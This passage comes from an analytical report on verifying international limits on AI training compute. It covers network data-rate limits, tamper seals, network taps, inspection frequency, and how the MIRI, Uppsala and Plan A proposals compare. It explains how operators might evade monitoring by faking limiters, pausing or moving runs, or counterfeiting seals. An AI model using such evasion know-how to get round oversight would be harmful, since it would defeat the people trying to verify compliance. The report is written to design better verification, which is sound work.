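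The right data-rate limit also depends on the number of GPUs in the group. The same researchers estimate that 72 GPUs answering text requests need about 1.4 megabytes per second, so the limit that worked for two small servers would be slightly too low for that group.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, as an example, that such a limit could slow a violator down by a factor of 100, which would stretch a 29-day run to almost eight years. They didn't measure this, but their traffic figures allow a rough check. Their ordinary training run sent over 10 TB between the servers. Sending 10 TB takes about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second and 116 days at 1 megabyte per second, about 2,000 times as long. The low-communication version sent about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at the slower speed, about 20 times as long as the ordinary run's 83 minutes.

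Compression could weaken the limit further. If the operator compressed its updates as much as the Covenant-72B volunteers did, the 100 GB would shrink to less than 1 GB and cross the link in about 11 minutes. The limit would then barely slow the training of a small model.

It would be a greater obstacle to a frontier run. Even with that compression, one update to a trillion-parameter model is about 27 GB, and each group would need 7.6 hours to send it. Covenant-72B exchanged updates about every 20 minutes among at most 20 copies of the model. A site with 98,000 GPUs in groups of 72 would have about 1,360 copies. Nobody has shown that so many copies can train a good model while exchanging updates so rarely.

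Each group can also train a model by itself. A group of 72 chips would need 11 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP but only 13 months to perform 10²⁴, so the method suits a high threshold better than a low one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the method may not stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or training that updates only a small fraction of a model's weights.

### A network that takes days to rebuild

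The limiter in these tests was software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fake, and an operator could also turn it off after the inspectors left. A physical restriction would be much stronger. At a site that the agreement reserved for inference, the operator could remove the fast cables and switches between groups, and inspectors could seal the empty ports.

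Inspectors could then check the network on any day, whether or not the chips were busy. A violator would have to rebuild it before training at full speed and take it apart again before each visit. Suppose the network needs one cable for each of 16,000 GPUs, and each cable takes two minutes to connect or disconnect. Either job would take 533 person-hours. With two hours' notice of a visit, the violator would need 267 people to disconnect the cables in time, and they still couldn't restore the broken seals on the ports.

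This makes a data center somewhat like an enrichment plant, where an operator would need longer than the notice period to make the pipework look innocent again. It doesn't help at sites where the agreement allows large training runs, because those sites need the fast network. Inspectors there would have to rely more on the operator's records and on re-execution.

### How ready the devices are

Basic traffic monitors could be in use soon. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers would need a couple of person-weeks to install them. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts of data between readings, but a separate alarm would catch transfers of more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to repeat the tests on more realistic hardware and have other researchers try to defeat the system.

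Sturdier versions exist as prototypes. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design has used separate network processors to limit traffic, and both Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built network taps.

Nobody has yet built the full fingerprinting gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that work at that speed. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months and cost more in salaries than in parts.

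Even with a working gateway, most of the work would remain. Someone would still have to install taps on every outside link of a busy data center, monitor the building and set up the isolated facility for audits. The paper leaves the last two tasks to other researchers.

### What inspectors would do, and how often

With these devices in place, inspectors wouldn't need to arrive while a run was under way. They would check that the meters, taps and seals were genuine and undamaged, and that no cable bypassed them. A violator would gain little from pausing the run, because that wouldn't repair a broken seal.

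Inspectors could check a sample of the racks. A forbidden run on 10,000 chips would occupy about 139 of the 1,360 racks, or roughly 10 percent. If the violator had to break the seal on each of them, the chance of finding at least one broken seal among 29 random racks would be

1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.95

At 15 minutes per rack, one team could do this in a day. If inspectors recognized only half of the broken seals, they would have to check 59 racks.

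The number of visits depends on how quickly the devices report. With metal seals, inspectors learn of a break only when they come, so they would need to visit about once a month to have a good chance of interrupting a 29-day run. Electronic seals could report an opening within a day, and the inspectorate could send a team at once. Routine visits would then mainly guard against devices that sent false reports. With four random visits a year, the chance that one falls within a 29-day run is

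1 − (1 − 29/365)⁴ = 0.28

With 12 visits, it is 63 percent. A violator that escaped detection during the run could still be caught on a later visit if a damaged or counterfeit device were still in place.

Nuclear inspectors visit less often than this. In 2023, the IAEA had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under its safeguards and carried out 3,136 inspections and other field visits. That is an average of about 2.4 visits each, though sensitive plants receive many more.

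### Spying, false alarms and defeated seals

Operators would worry most about the network taps. The proposed gateway sits where traffic is no longer encrypted, so a device that the operator doesn't trust would handle customers' messages. The splitter lets the operator check everything the device sends out, and the operator controls a second timing stage that blocks signals hidden in the light. The gateway could also hash encrypted traffic, with the operator storing the keys for later audits. The other devices reveal much less. A link monitor needs to measure only how much data passes, though even this could give clues about the models in use.

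Faulty devices could cause frequent false alarms. If each of 1,360 rack seals had a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day, about 1.4 would fail each day, or about 500 a year. Inspectors would soon lose the host's cooperation if they treated every failure as a violation, but ignoring failures would let a violator blame tampering on a faulty seal. If each rack had two seals that failed independently, both seals on the same rack would fail on the same day about once every two years. A power cut or a bad batch of seals could still disable many at once.

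The agreement could also require the operator to switch off any rack without a working seal until someone replaced the seal. One rack is less than 0.1 percent of such a site, so an honest operator would lose little. A violator that needed 139 racks couldn't blame ordinary faults for all the broken seals without a noticeable rise in the failure rate.

A government could also learn to defeat the seals, especially if it could practice on copies. According to DSIAC, a US defense information center, the IAEA is concerned that someone could bypass its seals and repair them, or replace them with counterfeits. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have responded with a prototype made of a material that "bruises" when someone tampers with it. The IAEA also has outside experts look for weaknesses in its seals before inspectors use them.

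Using several kinds of device makes deception harder. If a violator had an 80 percent chance of fooling each of three independent devices, its chance of fooling all three would be

0.8³ = 0.51

The seals, cameras and meters would have to be independent of each other. If they shared a manufacturer or stored their secret keys in the same place, one flaw or one bribed employee could defeat all three.

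## What current proposals for AI agreements ask inspectors to do

Three recent proposals for AI agreements rely on continuous monitoring at known sites. They differ in who would inspect and who could stop an inspection.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In June 2026, three researchers using arms control data from Uppsala University in Sweden outlined a new inspectorate. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen.

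### Approval before training starts

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. Before starting a supervised run, the developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

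The agreement's technical body, which coordinates verification, could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. An honest developer could obey and lose little, because it could later resume from a checkpoint.

Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at all declared sites. The technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-execution. If it decided that these could not rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors or devices would confirm that they stayed off. Under this rule, the operator has to run the site in a way that inspectors can check, so inspectors don't have to prove that a run took place.

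Much of the inspectors' early work would be finding chips and bringing them under supervision. The draft sets out a possible schedule:

| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 10,000 H100 equivalents |
| 10 days | More than 1,000 |
| 100 days | More than 100 |
| 2 years | More than 16 |

On the first day, inspectors would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Later, they would accompany chips to monitored sites. They would also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, so an operator could not explain a missing chip just by claiming to have scrapped it.

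### A veto over challenge inspections

Article X of the MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country at suspected secret sites. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. This would make it harder to leave with a training checkpoint saved on a drive than it would be under chemical weapons inspections, where inspectors can't search people.

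But the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to the inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes to stop it.

The veto also affects the warning time. Suppose Washington first asks Beijing for an explanation, and Beijing has five days to respond. If the council then debates for two days and inspectors enter a day after it agrees, Beijing will have had eight days' warning of the accusation, though it may not have known the exact site the whole time.

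At an undeclared site, stopping the run during those eight days would not hide the violation, because any cluster there with more computing power than 16 H100s breaks the agreement even when it is switched off. At eight chips per server, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers, which would be hard to move unnoticed, but a cluster of 100 chips has only 13, which would fit in a truck.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It with many of the same articles, removes the veto, so no single country could block a visit. A majority of a 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection, and an international agency would carry it out. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the council. In both drafts, however, the inspected country has to approve the members of the team. Lists of inspectors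 approved in advance would keep this from delaying each visit.

Neither version of Article X specifies how long inspectors may stay, which rooms they may enter or which records the operator must preserve after notice. As the Uber raid showed, the right to enter a building does little to help inspectors if someone can lock or delete the data remotely.

### Alarms that send inspectors

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) starts from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In 95 percent of cases under two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution in 47 percent of cases. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors.

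These figures can help negotiators see what governments have been willing to accept, but they do not show which arrangements caught more violations. Treaties with many members also differ from two-party treaties in subject and purpose, so the type of inspector may not explain the greater use of remote monitoring.

The researchers propose a new organization modeled on the OPCW, with two layers of verification and a separate right to challenge:

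- **Continuous monitoring.** A global network collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
- **On-site inspections.** Inspectors visit when the data looks unusual or a government asks, and make routine visits to the most important sites.
- **Automatic challenges.** An unusual pattern of computing activity triggers a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

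The automatic trigger is a response to the chemical weapons treaty, whose challenge inspections have gone unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments avoid accusing a violator with a powerful ally, so verification can't depend on them to make accusations.

An automatic trigger can also act on much weaker evidence than a government would. Suppose ten of 1,000 monitored sites hide a forbidden run. In a year, the system flags nine of them, along with 5 percent of the 990 honest sites, or about 50. The share of flagged sites that are guilty is

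9 / (9 + 50) = 15 percent

A government whose accusations were right 15 percent of the time would soon lose credibility. But in an automatic system, making 59 visits to find nine violations might be a reasonable use of inspectors if hosts saw the visits as routine.

Setting the trigger would be difficult. If it were too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on ordinary equipment failures. If the parties published the exact threshold, a violator could stay just below it. The researchers leave trigger calibration, staffing and the terms of access to later work.

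| Question | MIRI draft | Companion draft | Uppsala design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | American and Chinese inspectors for training runs; jointly approved teams for challenges | A new international agency | A new international organization |
| What sets off a challenge? | Credible information and agreement between the United States and China | Credible information and a majority vote | An automatic alarm |
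| How much notice? | Up to 24 hours after the council's decision | Up to 24 hours after the agency's call | Not specified |
| What can inspectors see in a challenge? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who receives information about declared runs? | Both governments | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | Not specified |
| Is there a rule on pausing a run before a visit? | No | No | No |
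| Is there a rule on moving a run? | Only on moving chips | Only on moving chips | No |

### Plan A's monitored sites

Plan A depends more on equipment than on visits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), governments would trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and each government's auditors would have access to the other's monitored data centers, called "whitesites". Each government would also install devices in the other's facilities. At sites meant only for running finished models, operators would remove the fast network between racks, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work.

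The plan also leaves fewer secrets that inspectors might learn, because developers would publish much of their research. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic bargain as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fear that the other will race ahead.

Some chips would escape monitoring under Plan A. A comment on *additional research for plan a* quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. If the world had 20 million H100 equivalents, that would be 20,000 to 280,000. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two weeks on the smaller number and about a day on the larger. Plan A therefore could not prevent hidden runs of that size. It would protect by keeping any hidden project much smaller than what a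 government could do openly.

The estimate also suggests how strict monitoring at declared sites needs to be. Suppose a country has 20 percent of the world's computing power at declared sites and hides another 0.1 percent. Its declared chips outnumber its hidden ones by

20 / 0.1 = 200

If monitoring slows forbidden training at the declared sites by more than 200 times, the country would do better to use its hidden chips. If it hides 1.4 percent of its chips, that threshold drops to 14 times. Above the threshold, spending money on finding hidden chips would do more good than monitoring known ones more strictly.

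### A run that stops an hour before inspectors arrive

Suppose a developer is training a forbidden model at a declared site and stops an hour before inspectors arrive. None of the three proposals depends on the inspectors seeing the run in progress, but the evidence they would have is very different under each one.

| Proposal | Evidence from before the stop | How the developer might still escape |
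|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Observations by inspectors and devices already at the site | Make forbidden training look like permitted work |
| Plan A | Recorded network traffic that inspectors can check by re-execution | Defeat the devices, or train on hidden chips |
| Uppsala design | Grid data and any readings the developer volunteered | Withhold detailed readings and give the chips permitted work during the visit |

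The MIRI draft handles this case best on paper, because a large run without written approval is a violation from its first day and the chips must stay off if nobody can verify their use. How well this works in practice depends on methods that the technical body hasn't chosen yet. Plan A could produce equally strong evidence, but Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

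The Uppsala design is the weakest here because ordinary grid data is too coarse to reveal training, and a violator is unlikely to volunteer detailed power readings. Requiring large sites to provide these readings would fix much of the problem.

A run that is moved is harder to deal with than one that is paused. Both drafts have rules on moving chips, but those rules don't cover a checkpoint sent by cable from one declared site to another. Continuous monitoring at both sites should still detect the training, but a challenge inspection at only one of them might not.

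### Inspectors who never leave

Stationing inspectors permanently at a site would eliminate the hour's warning. The best-known precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned an entire class of American and Soviet missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked that no truck leaving the gate carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. The inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to hold a missile, and in some cases x-ray them, but they could not enter the factories.

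Gate inspections worked at Votkinsk because a missile is large and has to leave by road. Inspectors at a data center's gate would not see a trained model sent out over a cable, and they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was being used legally. Resident inspectors would need to see the list of running jobs, the power readings and the network equipment, which is far more access than the treaty gave inspectors at Votkinsk.

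Domestic regulators already have that kind of access in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are on site. Foreign inspectors would be more controversial, but these cases show that businesses can operate with officials permanently in the building.

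Continuous presence takes many people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times requires at least

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

or about five, allowing for leave and illness. If the United States and China each kept one inspector on duty at 50 sites, they would need 500 people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's entire inspectorate at about 100. A cheaper arrangement would have two residents work normal hours while devices watched the site at night. They could respond to an alarm within minutes and would know the site well enough to notice a new cable or an unfamiliar job.

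### Finding enough inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for engineers with the companies it inspected. Engineers who expected to return to the industry might also hesitate to upset a future employer.

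But most of the work doesn't require a leading AI researcher. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stayed where they were. Technicians could also examine seals and trace cables. An inspectorate of 232 people, the number Shavit estimated for checking chips worldwide, might need only 20 specialists to study training records. If it paid them $1 million each and everyone else $130,000, the annual payroll would be

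20 × $1 million + 212 × $130,000 = $47.6 million

This is small compared with the $400 million cost of the chips in one cluster of 16,000 H100s. Governments could afford it, although an international organization might struggle to justify such unequal salaries.

Training inspectors before an agreement exists would also help. Auditors who learned to examine training clusters under the September 2026 pact between the US president and AI companies could later work for an international inspectorate or teach its staff.

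Expertise would also go out of date quickly. The chemical weapons treaty's procedures have changed little since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change urgent limits for 30 days, but either member of the council could veto the change.

### Inspection as espionage

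The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to weaken the inspected state. In their view, an agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other. Daley's *Proving the Negative* applies this argument to AI. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which includes human inspectors among its tools, also lists the tradeoff between transparency and security among the main challenges. Another challenge it lists is that showing a forbidden activity did not happen is harder than showing that it did.

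An inspector at a data center might learn how a developer trains its models, what customers ask its models, or how to break into its network. Some of these secrets are small enough to memorize, so searching inspectors for storage drives would not stop every leak. Friedman argues that Plan A's verification can't be "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

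This objection applies especially to the MIRI draft, whose technical body must give both governments everything it receives, including reports on declared runs. According to the draft, the two governments would insist on drawing their own conclusions. Under the companion draft, the agency would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation. That would protect developers better, but a government that distrusted the agency would have less evidence of its own.

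One solution is to limit what inspectors see, either by re-running computations on isolated computers or by having inspectors follow fixed routes, as they do at enrichment plants. Baker concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would pose problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

At sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centers, the MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less foreign access. This makes the agreement easier for governments to sign, but those sites are where a government would most likely put a forbidden run. The automated checks there would need to be better than those at commercial sites, or the limited access could undermine the whole agreement.

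### Designing for the worst case

Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification for the worst case. A government with unlimited money might bribe inspectors, counterfeit seals and build a secret chip factory. Negotiators who insisted on defeating all of these schemes could make demands that nobody would accept, and end up with no inspections.

Inspections can deter a violation without being certain to catch it. Suppose a government would gain 1 from a successful forbidden run and lose 5 if inspectors caught it. With a probability of detection *p*, cheating stops paying when

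(1 − p) × 1 < p × 5

which is true for any *p* above 1/6, or about 17 percent. If the penalty were only as large as the gain, inspectors would need a better than even chance.

This reasoning works well for an agreement that only requires governments to declare large runs, because the other governments can tolerate an occasional undeclared run. But according to MIRI's proposal, a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, so even a small chance of missing one is serious. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might also not be deterred by any penalty. In both cases, the agreement's design has to take the worst case into account.

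The MIRI draft includes a hypothetical sequence for building up to the ban gradually, starting with joint declarations and shared information. The United States and China would then exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers and announce large training runs in advance. Before the ban took effect, they would test ways of verifying chip use. Those tests could include a planned pause, in which one side stops a training run before a visit and the other tries to find out what the run was.
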